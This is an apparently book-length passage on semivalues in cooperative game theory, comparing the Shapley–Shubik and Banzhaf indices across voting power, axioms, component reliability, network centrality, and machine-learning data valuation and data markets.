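Each order has exactly one median party, so the parties' probabilities of being the median add up to 1, even if they have nothing to divide. This measures influence over the content of a decision, not over whether a given proposal passes. However, Coleman saw little basis for ordering voters along a continuum, and many proposals involve more than one dimension. The measure also assumes that all orders are equally likely, which is a strong assumption for parties that usually line up in the same order from left to right.

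In *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*, Laruelle and Valenciano distinguish two kinds of committee. A take-it-or-leave-it committee can only accept or reject outside proposals. In their view, the central question for a member of such a committee is how often the member gets the result he or she wants, more than how often the member is decisive. A bargaining committee can adjust a proposal in search of an agreement that everyone accepts, and the voting rule affects the strength of each member's bargaining position.

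They model the bargaining committee with a weighted generalisation of John Nash's bargaining theory. The members choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, each raised to the power of that member's bargaining weight. If they have a prize of 1 to divide and get nothing without agreement, their shares are proportional to the weights. Using the Shapley–Shubik scores as weights gives those scores as shares. But doubling all the weights would leave the shares unchanged, so making the weights add up to 1 is only a convention. Napel also notes that the bargaining protocols that lead to the Shapley–Shubik index seem less natural than those behind the nucleolus. In one of the Shapley–Shubik protocols, the voting rule affects only who makes the next proposal, and acceptance always requires unanimity.

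Alvin Roth proposed another reading in 1977, in which a value can express what a position in a game is worth to a player. This worth depends on the player's attitude to strategic risk, the uncertainty about how bargaining with the others will go. Einy and Haimanko explain this attitude with a voting game in which t members must agree. A player who is neutral towards strategic risk is indifferent between being one of the t members and a lottery that makes the player a dictator with probability 1/t and a null player otherwise. This neutrality gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

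A player with the Banzhaf value as a utility function would accept a much smaller chance of being dictator, 1/2^(t−1). With three members that is 1/4 instead of 1/3. Haimanko calls this strong strategic risk aversion, in which players are too pessimistic about their bargaining abilities. The three players' valuations add up to only 3/4, which is consistent because each player is assessing a prospect, not receiving a share. The description fits other games less well. In the Catalan parliament, all five parties have higher Banzhaf scores than Shapley scores, so the players described as pessimistic value every position more highly.

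Roth explains what someone who uses the Shapley–Shubik index would have to believe. His reading is not a separate reason for the fixed total, because setting the lottery's probability at 1/t already means assuming that the values t equal members place on their positions add up to 1.

### Evidence from shareholders

Observations could in principle help to choose between the indices, although power is hard to observe. Leech compared the indices with studies of which large shareholders effectively control British companies. A shareholder in control should have a score close to 1. Leech found that the Shapley–Shubik index did not fit this evidence, but found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

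The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik scores can differ widely. Consider a company where one shareholder has 20% of the votes and infinitely many tiny shareholders have the rest. If the small shareholders each vote yes with probability 1/2, they split into 40% on each side, so the large shareholder decides every vote and has a Banzhaf score of 1. If they instead share a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the large shareholder decides only when that probability is between 3/8 and 5/8, so the Shapley–Shubik score is 1/4.

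Leech excludes votes on how to divide the profits, because a minority shareholder with a score near 1 would seem able to take nearly all of them. The evidence supports using the Banzhaf index to measure control over policy, but has little bearing on how to measure shares of a prize.

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, relies on Leech's work in preferring the Banzhaf index to the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies with a few large members and many small ones. However, it uses the normalised version, which can show how a new threshold would redistribute influence among the members but not whether all of them would have more influence or less.

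### Axioms that make the size weights equal

Some axioms lead to the Shapley–Shubik index without mentioning a total. Einy and Haimanko's gain-loss axiom requires that if a change of voting game raises one player's power, it lowers someone else's, but does not specify whose or by how much.

In the threshold games, all players are in the same position, so a semivalue gives each of them the same score, q(s). If q(2) were larger than q(1), moving from the game with s = 1 to the game with s = 2 would raise every player's score, which the axiom forbids. The same argument applies to any two sizes, so all the size weights must be equal. The size weights of a semivalue add up to 1, so each is 1/n.

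Einy and Haimanko combine gain-loss with transfer, symmetry and the null-player property, without assuming a semivalue at the start. Only multiples of the Shapley–Shubik index satisfy all four conditions. If the null-player property is replaced with the requirement that a player who adds v(i) to every coalition must score v(i), only the index itself remains. Transfer is essential because it rules out the normalised Banzhaf index, which satisfies gain-loss since its scores always add up to 1.

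Whether gain-loss is reasonable depends on what power means. When a committee of three moves from unanimity to simple majority, each member's chance of being decisive doubles, so nobody loses influence. This result is sensible if power means influence, but gain-loss rules it out. Einy and Haimanko say the axiom expresses the constant-sum nature of power as their index measures it. The axiom is weaker than efficiency, but the reason for accepting it is the same.

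The axiom also fails outside voting games. If the two firms could earn twice as much in every coalition, both Shapley values would double. Einy and Haimanko note that the axiom would have to apply only to games with the same v(N) and concede that this makes it much less attractive as a substitute for efficiency.

Douglas Blair and Richard McLean's 1990 condition requires a player choosing which game to enter to be indifferent among all threshold games, the voting games in which a coalition wins if it has at least a set number of members. This means that q(0), q(1) and the rest are equal. The condition is weaker than gain-loss and symmetry together, and it can replace gain-loss in Einy and Haimanko's theorem. But it is hard to see why a player should be indifferent between majority rule and unanimity unless the player already expects an equal share of the same prize under both.

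Laruelle and Valenciano's condition of 2001 looks at a single minimal winning coalition S that stops winning. The members of S lose power and the outsiders gain some, and the total loss must equal the total gain. Under a semivalue, each of the s members loses p(s−1) and each of the n − s outsiders gains p(s), so the condition is

s × p(s−1) = (n−s) × p(s).

This is the balance that efficiency requires at every coalition. As Einy and Haimanko observe, the condition alone makes the total the same in all games, so it is much closer to efficiency than gain-loss is.

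Suppose parties 1 and 2 in the Catalan parliament could no longer pass proposals without a third party. Under the Shapley value, each of them would lose 1/20 and each of the other three would gain 1/30, so 1/10 would move from the pair to the other three. Under the Banzhaf value, each of the two would lose 1/16 and each of the other three would gain 1/16, so the total would rise by 1/16.

If the average loss must equal the average gain, the condition becomes p(s−1) = p(s), which gives the Banzhaf value. The choice between the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices then depends on whether total or average losses and gains should be equal. Laruelle and Valenciano (2001), in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited*, characterise both indices with lists of axioms that differ in only one place. Simple normalising axioms then fix the zero point and the unit.

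*On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) replaces efficiency with the condition that a player's power equals the average of that player's power in the games that remain when each player in turn leaves. This must hold in at least one suitable game without a veto player for each set of players. In the three-member council under simple majority, if B or C leaves, A and the remaining member must agree, and A has a Shapley score of 1/2. If A leaves, A has no power. The average is (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/3, which is A's Shapley score in the full council. The Banzhaf value gives the same average, but A's Banzhaf score in the full council is 1/2.

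The condition constrains total power because it counts a player's power as zero when that player leaves. Summed over all players, it requires the total power in the full game to equal the average total in the smaller games. If the average had covered only the departures of B and C, the Banzhaf value, but not the Shapley value, would have met the condition in this council.

### Merging two players

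Ehud Lehrer's 1988 axioms concern mergers between players. *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* defines the game after player j merges into player i so that a coalition with i is worth what it was originally worth with both i and j, and a coalition without i keeps its original worth. Lehrer's 2-efficiency axiom requires the merged player's score to equal the sum of the two original scores.

In the Catalan parliament, parties 2 and 3 have 65 seats between them. If they merged, they would win with any one of the other three parties and lose only if all three united against them. The merged party has a swing when it joins six of the eight coalitions of the others, so its Banzhaf score is 3/4, the sum of the two parties' separate scores of 3/8 each. Their separate Shapley scores add up to 7/15, but the merged party's Shapley score is 1/2.

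To see why this works for Banzhaf, take any coalition S without i and j. Player i can join S or S with j, and player j can join S or S with i. The four marginal contributions add up to

2 × [v(S with i and j) − v(S)],

which is twice what the merged player adds to S. The game has one player fewer after the merger, so each contribution has twice the Banzhaf weight, and the two sides are equal.

Unanimity games show that no other semivalue has this property. If t members must agree and two of them merge, t − 1 members remain. The condition is therefore

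2 × g(t) = g(t−1).

Suppose every member must agree and merging two members leaves their combined score unchanged. A single member scores 1, so each additional member halves the individual score, giving 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These are the Banzhaf scores, and the scores in such unanimity games determine the whole semivalue. Under the Shapley value, when three members must all agree, two of them have a combined score of 2/3 separately but only 1/2 after merging.

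Lehrer also considered a weaker axiom, superadditivity, under which two players must not lose by merging but may gain. For consistent semivalues it leads to the same place. For each coalition S of s other players, the merger changes the pair's total by

[p(s) − p(s+1)] × [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)],

where the weights are those before the merger. The second bracket is positive if the two players need each other and negative if either can do the other's job. Unless p(s) = p(s+1), there are games in which merging costs the pair something. So all the coalition weights must be equal, and a gain turns out to be impossible as well.

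In *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance*, Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) report André Casajus's proof that 2-efficiency and one other requirement characterise the Banzhaf value among all rules for variable sets of players, without assuming linearity or symmetry. The other requirement is that a player who adds v(i) to every coalition gets v(i).

Béal and colleagues propose their own axiom for a fixed set of players. If one coalition gains some worth and another loses the same amount, players who belong to both must get the same payoff as before. For example, suppose firm A can earn 10 alone, firm B can earn 20 alone, and together they can earn 50. Move 10 from the pair to A alone, so that A earns 20 alone and the pair earns 40. Firm A now adds 20 whether or not B is there, so it must get 20. Because A belongs to both coalitions, the transfer cannot change its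 payoff, so A must also get 20 in the original game, which is its Banzhaf value. Similar transfers give the Banzhaf value for any player in any game. But the axiom comes close to assuming outright that coalition size does not matter, which is how Béal and colleagues interpret it.

### Voting through delegates

Under Owen's composition property, a voter's score in a two-tier vote equals their score within their group multiplied by the score of the group's delegate in the council. Dubey, Einy and Haimanko, in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005), characterise the Banzhaf index using this property, the transfer axiom and a positivity condition, under which no voter has negative power and at least one has positive power.

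Suppose three delegates decide by simple majority. One represents a group of three voters, who also decide by simple majority, and the other two represent only themselves. A voter in the group has a swing when the other two members disagree and the other two delegates disagree. The voter's Banzhaf score is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the product of the scores in the two tiers, as the property requires. The voter's Shapley score is 2/15, whereas the product of the Shapley scores in the two tiers is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

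The property covers only groups in which one side wins whenever the other loses, and it can fail for other groups. Suppose there are two groups of two, and everyone in both tiers must agree. Each voter's Shapley score is 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so the Shapley value multiplies correctly. The Banzhaf score is 1/8 rather than the product, 1/4, because a delegate whose group must be unanimous votes yes with probability 1/4 rather than 1/2.

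The property is very useful to anyone who already accepts random voting, and it can explain why governments might form the Mediterranean bloc. Suppose the four governments decide the bloc's vote by a majority of their own 28 votes, split 10, 8, 5 and 5. The largest can win with any one of the others, so the scores inside the bloc are 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Multiplying these by the bloc's score of 0.355 gives each government's influence in the Council.

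| Votes | Influence alone | Influence through the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.267 |
| 8 | 0.093 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.089 |

The largest government would more than double its influence and the two smallest would increase theirs by about half, while the government with eight votes would lose slightly. Neither the fall from 0.322 to 0.247 nor the rise from 0.325 to 0.355 shows these individual changes.

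### Whether the axioms support the weights

For a semivalue, each of these axioms amounts to a short condition on the weights or on the scores in unanimity games.

| Axiom | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-loss, or indifference among threshold games | q(0) = q(1) = ... = q(n−1) | Shapley |
| Total loss equals total gain | s × p(s−1) = (n−s) × p(s) | Shapley |
| Neutrality towards strategic risk | g(t) = 1/t | Shapley |
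| Invariance to transfers of worth | p(0) = p(1) = ... = p(n−1) | Banzhaf |
| 2-efficiency | 2 × g(t) = g(t−1) | Banzhaf |

Every successful characterisation shows that an axiom is equivalent to a formula. The axiom can still support the formula if people have reason to accept it before they know which weights it produces. Indifference among threshold games and invariance to transfers offer little support of this kind, because the only obvious reason to accept them is a prior belief in the weights.

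Gain-loss and the merger axioms do better, since they concern events that people can judge directly. But gain-loss is convincing only to someone who already thinks of power as a share. The merger axioms rest on the claim that two players should not lose by acting as one. If so, three players should not lose either, but under Banzhaf they can, as the three of five equal members did. The loss of freedom that Abizadeh and Vetta describe applies to blocs of every size, so it is hard to see why blocs of two should be exempt.

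Felsenthal and Machover similarly think that the Banzhaf value is justified by the probability that a voter is decisive, and that axioms add nothing to this justification. They think axioms are the only plausible support for the Shapley–Shubik index, because they do not believe that random-order stories describe how coalitions form. The median model answers this objection better than they allow, at least for committees that negotiate over a single scale.

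Efficiency affects which index the axioms select, not just the units in which power is measured. Abe describes it as a normalisation requirement, under which the players' power shares sum to one. But it is the only axiom in Abe's characterisation of the Shapley–Shubik index that the Banzhaf value fails, and changing the units cannot turn one index into the other.

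## Weights chosen for reliability, networks and data

Engineers ask how likely a component is to decide whether a system runs, much as Penrose asked how likely a voter is to decide the outcome of a vote. The system is a simple game in which a coalition of components wins if the system runs when only those components work. But engineers often know how reliable the components are, and they use those reliabilities to set the weights.

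### Components of a system

In the late 1960s the statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum defined a component's importance as the probability that the system runs if the component works but stops if it fails. When all components work independently with the same probability p, this importance is the binomial semivalue with α = p.

Suppose a system runs as long as at least two of its three components work, and each component works independently with probability p. A component is decisive when exactly one of the other two works, which has probability 2p(1−p). The three components' probabilities of being decisive sum to 6p(1−p), which is 1.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.54 at p = 0.9.

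This total is the rate at which the system's reliability, 3p² − 2p³, rises with p. When p increases from 0.90 to 0.91, reliability rises from 0.972 to about 0.977, an increase roughly 0.54 times the improvement in each component.

The value of p also affects the relative importance of components. A system that needs component 1 and at least one of components 2 and 3 corresponds to the game [3; 2, 1, 1] from earlier. At p = 0.5, component 1 has importance 0.75 and the others 0.25 each. At p = 0.9, component 1 has importance 0.99 and the others 0.09 each, because components 2 and 3 each matter only when the other fails, which is now rare.

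Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan proposed a different measure in 1975, the probability that a component's failure is the one that brings the system down. If components fail one at a time and stay broken, exactly one failure does this, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the components also have independent and identically distributed lifetimes, every order of failure is equally likely, and the measure is the Shapley value. In the second system, component 1 brings the system down if it fails first or second. The probability of this is 2/3, which equals its Shapley score from earlier.

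As identical components age, their common probability p of still working falls from 1 to 0, and the Barlow–Proschan measure averages Birnbaum's measure evenly over that range. In the two-out-of-three system, Birnbaum's measure for each component is 2p(1−p), which averages 1/3.

The Barlow–Proschan probabilities add up to 1 even if the lifetimes differ. If a system needs both of its components, and they fail at constant rates, one three times the other, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. These probabilities form one of Weber's random-order values, not a semivalue.

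### Nodes in a network

Network analysts use semivalues to rank nodes, such as airports or people who might spread a disease. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (Szczepański, 2015) explains how a measure of group centrality assigns a worth to every set of nodes, and how the Shapley value or another semivalue turns these worths into a score for each node.

A simple measure of a group's centrality is the number of nodes outside the group that are linked to a member. In a line of three nodes, A–B–C, A and C are each worth 1 alone, and B is worth 2. Every pair is worth 1. All three together are worth 0, because no node is left outside.

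As *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* points out, putting all the weight on the empty coalition gives the standard measure for single nodes, here the number of links. The scores are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to twice the number of links. The Shapley scores are −1/6, 1/3 and −1/6, which add up to 0. Both rules rank B first, and the totals are irrelevant to an analyst who wants to know which node matters most. The weights express how much a node's role in groups should count compared with its role alone.

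A ranking of single nodes can still be a poor guide to choosing a group. The same review describes a city with 12 districts that needs two hospitals. The two districts closest to all the others are next to each other, so hospitals there would serve the city less well than hospitals in some other pairs.

### Training examples

In data valuation, the players are the examples used to train a machine-learning model, and the worth of a coalition is the performance of a model trained only on that coalition's examples. The usual measure is accuracy on separate validation data, minus a baseline so that the empty coalition is worth 0. Researchers use the resulting scores to find mislabelled examples, choose training data and pay the people who supplied it.

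Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that efficiency is not essential here, because rescaling the scores does not change the ranking. That is a good reason to ignore the total, but it does not show that other weights would rank the examples better; for that, they rely on an argument about noise.

With 500 examples, the Shapley value puts 90% of its weight on coalitions of at least 50 others. One more example barely changes a model already trained on hundreds. Under mild conditions, an example's contribution to log-likelihood shrinks with the square of the coalition's size. Kwon and Zou also derive a formula for the variance of the average contribution at each size, and expect the signal-to-noise ratio to fall as coalitions grow. Their theorem covers only sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of the number of examples, so the evidence for large coalitions comes from experiments.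 In one, they mislabelled 10% of 200 examples. Average contributions to small coalitions clearly separated the correct examples from the mislabelled ones, but in coalitions of more than 150 the two groups overlapped in all four datasets.

They therefore propose semivalues based on beta distributions of the joining probability x. Their Beta(16,1) has density 16(1−x)^15, so x averages 1/17. With 200 examples, it puts about 99% of the weight on coalitions of fewer than 50 others, while the Shapley value puts 25% there.

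Kwon and Zou compared the weights on 15 classification datasets, using logistic regression and 50 repetitions. For the detection test, they flipped the labels of 10% of the examples, split the scores into two clusters and flagged every example that scored below the lower cluster's centre. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. A perfect F1 score is 1. In the second test, they trained a model on a quarter of the data, favouring high-scoring examples.

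| Weights | Detection, average F1 | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Joining one other only | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4), which favours large coalitions | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out (the marginal index) | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | 0.722 |

Moving weight from large coalitions to small ones improves only modestly on Shapley, especially in the second test. When the task was to remove the worst examples from the full dataset one by one, Shapley did slightly better than the alternatives.

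The paper's theorems do not single out Beta(16,1). One shows that two semivalues with the same total payout in every game are identical, which also follows from the threshold games. Another shows that choosing examples with probabilities proportional to the size of their beta scores gives an estimate with the smallest possible variance in the limit. The Shapley weights also satisfy that theorem's condition on the parameters.

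### Noise from training

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, consider a different source of noise, the randomness in how neural networks are usually trained, which makes accuracy vary between runs on the same data. Wang and Jia scored 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The rank correlation between runs, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

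Wang and Jia measure a semivalue's robustness by its "safety margin". Suppose example i leads example j by an average of at least τ at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the worths, in Euclidean distance, that can reverse the ranking of such a pair. They prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

The reason lies in the formula for the difference between the two scores, which is the sum of

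[p(s) + p(s+1)] × [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

over all coalitions S that contain neither example. The weights in the first bracket add up to 1. If i leads by exactly τ everywhere, the difference is therefore τ under every semivalue. The smallest change that reverses the ranking has length

τ / √(2 × sum of the squared weights).

Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, as they are under Banzhaf. Weights p that alternate above and below the Banzhaf weight by a constant amount have the same margin, but they also give the same rankings. With 20 examples, the margin is about 362τ for Banzhaf, 9.2τ for Shapley and 0.7τ for leave-one-out.

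The result depends on how the margin is defined. The margin counts an error in the worth of any coalition equally, and it considers only pairs in which one example leads the other at every coalition size. Those two choices almost guarantee that the result will be equal weight on every coalition.

Banzhaf and Beta(16,1) also put almost all their weight on different coalitions. With 200 examples, Banzhaf puts over 99% of its weight on coalitions of 80 to 120 other examples, and Beta(16,1) puts less than 0.1% there. Wang and Jia report that Banzhaf beats Shapley and Beta Shapley at detecting bad data and at weighting examples when training involves randomness. Kwon and Zou's main tests used logistic regression, where this kind of noise matters less. The two sets of results are compatible, but neither shows which weights are best for data valuation in general.

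Explaining a classifier's decision about one image can call for more weight on large coalitions. *Seeing Through Distractions* treats parts of the image as players and the classifier's score for a class as the worth. In one experiment, all the dog images and some of the cat images in the training data had a red marker. Such a marker can raise the cat score when little of the animal is visible, yet lower it when the image is complete. If the marker's average contribution falls as more of the image appears, moving weight to larger coalitions lowers the marker's semivalue. The paper warns against taking this shift to the extreme, because a feature can give a class real support in partial images and still lower its score in the full one.

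The weights also affect how easy the scores are to estimate. For Banzhaf, an example's score is the average accuracy of models trained on random subsets that include it minus the average accuracy of models trained on random subsets that don't, so every trained model helps to score every example. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, note that this reuse extends to other semivalues, though the estimates can vary widely. They add that efficiency helps in practice, because regression methods for the Shapley value can use the known total as a constraint. For most other semivalues, these methods must also estimate the total, which adds error.

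Even Shapley estimates can be poor. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) computed exact Shapley values for one type of model and compared them with random-sampling estimates that took the same computing time. With 10 validation examples, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.93 for 150 training examples to 0.34 for 100,000. A bad ranking in a large dataset may therefore come from the sampling rather than the weights.

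### Whether new weights solve the problem

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* argues that choices about the worth function can matter as much as the choice of semivalue. For example, a linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution when fitted to fewer than 100 examples. The analyst can use another method for smaller coalitions or assign them the worth of an untrained model. This choice affects the scores without changing the final model.

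The study varied one choice at a time in three classification and two regression tasks. The first was the minimum size, up to a tenth of the dataset, for a coalition to count as trained. The second was whether to use mean squared error or its square root. The third was how heavily to penalise false positives relative to false negatives.

With payouts scaled to average 1, the first choice could change the median example's Shapley payout by about 5 in a credit dataset, and some payouts by up to 15. Across all the datasets and choices, between 2% and 5% of examples could move into or out of the lowest tenth, which a data-cleaning filter might delete. Someone who wants to favour a particular contributor can try many defensible settings with little extra computation, because the same trained models can often be reused.

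Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than Shapley rankings under the first choice, but about equally unstable under the other two. This difference arises because, in a large dataset, coalitions below a tenth of the total size have a tenth of the Shapley weight and almost none of the Banzhaf weight. The experiments did not cover Beta(16,1), but it gives these coalitions about 81% of the weight, so its scores are probably even more sensitive to this choice.

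*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that some earlier studies found Shapley scores far better than random selection for choosing training data, while others found them no better. It shows that without assumptions about the worth function, selection by Shapley scores may be no better than random selection.

For example, suppose images A and A′ are near-duplicates, and training on either one lets a model classify the same six validation images correctly. Training on image B lets it classify two others. The Shapley scores of A, A′ and B are 3, 3 and 2. A model trained on the two highest-scoring images, A and A′, classifies six validation images correctly. A model trained on a random pair classifies 7⅓ correctly on average, and one trained on A and B classifies all eight.

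Other weights cannot fix this, because A and A′ are interchangeable and every semivalue gives them the same score. The best single image is A or A′, and the best pair is one of them with B. If A and A′ score above B, the top two images are the duplicates. If they score below B, the top image is B, the worst single choice.

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) keep the Shapley value but change how they use it. Their method, NASH, scores each training example separately for every validation example. For each validation example, it adds up the selected training examples' scores and applies a function that flattens out as the sum grows. It then adds the results across all validation examples. A training example therefore gets little credit for helping with a validation example that the model probably already classifies correctly.

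In the example above, A and A′ each score 1/2 for each of the six images, and B scores 1 for each of the other two. With the function 1 − e^(−2x), the duplicates together get 5.19 and A with B gets 5.52. If the constant were 1 instead of 2, the duplicates would get the higher total.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets with logistic regression and on text tasks with the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B. It beat random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every size they tried. On clean data, ordinary Shapley selection was sometimes worse than random, and Banzhaf selection had the same weakness. Shapley selection improved as they added wrong labels. This fits the other findings, because a mislabelled example tends to do harm in most coalitions, which a single score can capture. Within NASH, Beta(4,1) could have an advantage when selecting very few examples,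 while leave-one-out did worse than Shapley and Banzhaf.

### Paying for data

The sum of the scores matters again when they become payments. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies data markets in which several sellers supply data for one model. The buyer pays a fee based on the model's performance, and the market divides it among the sellers. A market that promises to pass on exactly this fee needs an efficient rule, and the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

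The Shapley value rewards sellers for submitting the same data under several names. Han and colleagues assume diminishing returns, meaning that data never add more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, and that a second copy adds nothing. In their example with three sellers, one seller's data add 3 on their own, 2 on average when combined with one other seller's data, and 1 when combined with both others'. (The paper prints one of the two contributions behind that average as 0, which fits neither the average of 2 nor diminishing returns.) The seller gets 2 under both Shapley and Banzhaf. Adding one copy raises the seller's total across both copies to 7/3 under Shapley and leaves it at 2 under Banzhaf. As the seller adds more copies, the Shapley total approaches 3, the worth of the data alone, and the Banzhaf total falls towards 0.

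Han and colleagues prove that a semivalue never rewards copying in such games if and only if, for every coalition size, copying does not increase the seller's combined weight on coalitions of other sellers up to that size.

For semivalues that come from a distribution of x, one can see the effect directly. If a seller adds k copies, each of the k + 1 identities contributes only when the other k are absent, which has probability (1−x)^k. Copying therefore multiplies the seller's expected contribution at each x by

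(k+1)(1−x)^k.

At x = 1/2, where the Banzhaf value has all its probability, the factor is 1 for one copy, 3/4 for two and 1/2 for three. It is always below 1 for larger x, but for smaller x making a single copy is profitable. A semivalue of this kind is safe against copying in markets of every size only if x is never below 1/2.

This rules out the weights that worked best for finding mislabelled data. Under Beta(16,1), the factor for one copy averages 32/17, or about 1.88, so with diminishing returns a seller who copies their data once raises their total by at least 88%.

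The Banzhaf value resists copying, but its payments don't generally add up to the fee. When returns diminish, they can total more than the fee. Suppose the first three of five sellers to join each add 1 and the rest add nothing. The fee is then 3, but the Banzhaf payments total about 3.44. Rescaling the payments to match the fee fixes this but brings back some of the reward for copying. For example, suppose sellers A and B have data worth 6 each alone and 8 together, so each is paid 4. If A adds one copy of its data as an extra seller, A's total payment after rescaling rises to about 4.57.

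| Copies added by A | Shapley, A and B | Banzhaf, A and B | Banzhaf rescaled to 8, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| 1 | 4.67 and 3.33 | 4 and 3 | 4.57 and 3.43 |
| 2 | 5 and 3 | 3 and 2.5 | 4.36 and 3.64 |
| 3 | 5.2 and 2.8 | 2 and 2.25 | 3.76 and 4.24 |

The first copy leaves A's Banzhaf total at 4 but lowers B's, because A's data are now more likely to be there already when B joins. A therefore receives a larger share of the fee after rescaling. The gain from one copy is almost as large as under Shapley, but under rescaled Banzhaf a third copy leaves A worse off than having no copies.

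Han and colleagues used neural networks on three datasets to test what happens when a seller copies its data, and measured that seller's share of all payments. The share rose in every setting under the Shapley value, and they describe the Banzhaf value as robust. However, their theorem concerns the seller's unscaled total, and the table shows that the share can rise when the total does not.

They also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which cuts the Shapley weights on small coalitions without raising any others. Its weights sum to less than 1, so it is not a semivalue. In their three-seller example, it pays the seller 1.5 instead of 2. It never pays out more than the full fee, but it can pay out less.

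A data market that can verify its sellers' identities can treat each seller as one player, however many files they submit. Sellers then gain nothing by copying their own data, and the Shapley value divides the fee exactly. If sellers are anonymous, checking for identical files is not enough, because a seller can disguise a copy by adding a little noise. The market can instead pay unscaled Banzhaf scores, provided that someone else covers the difference when the scores total more than the fee and keeps the remainder when they total less.
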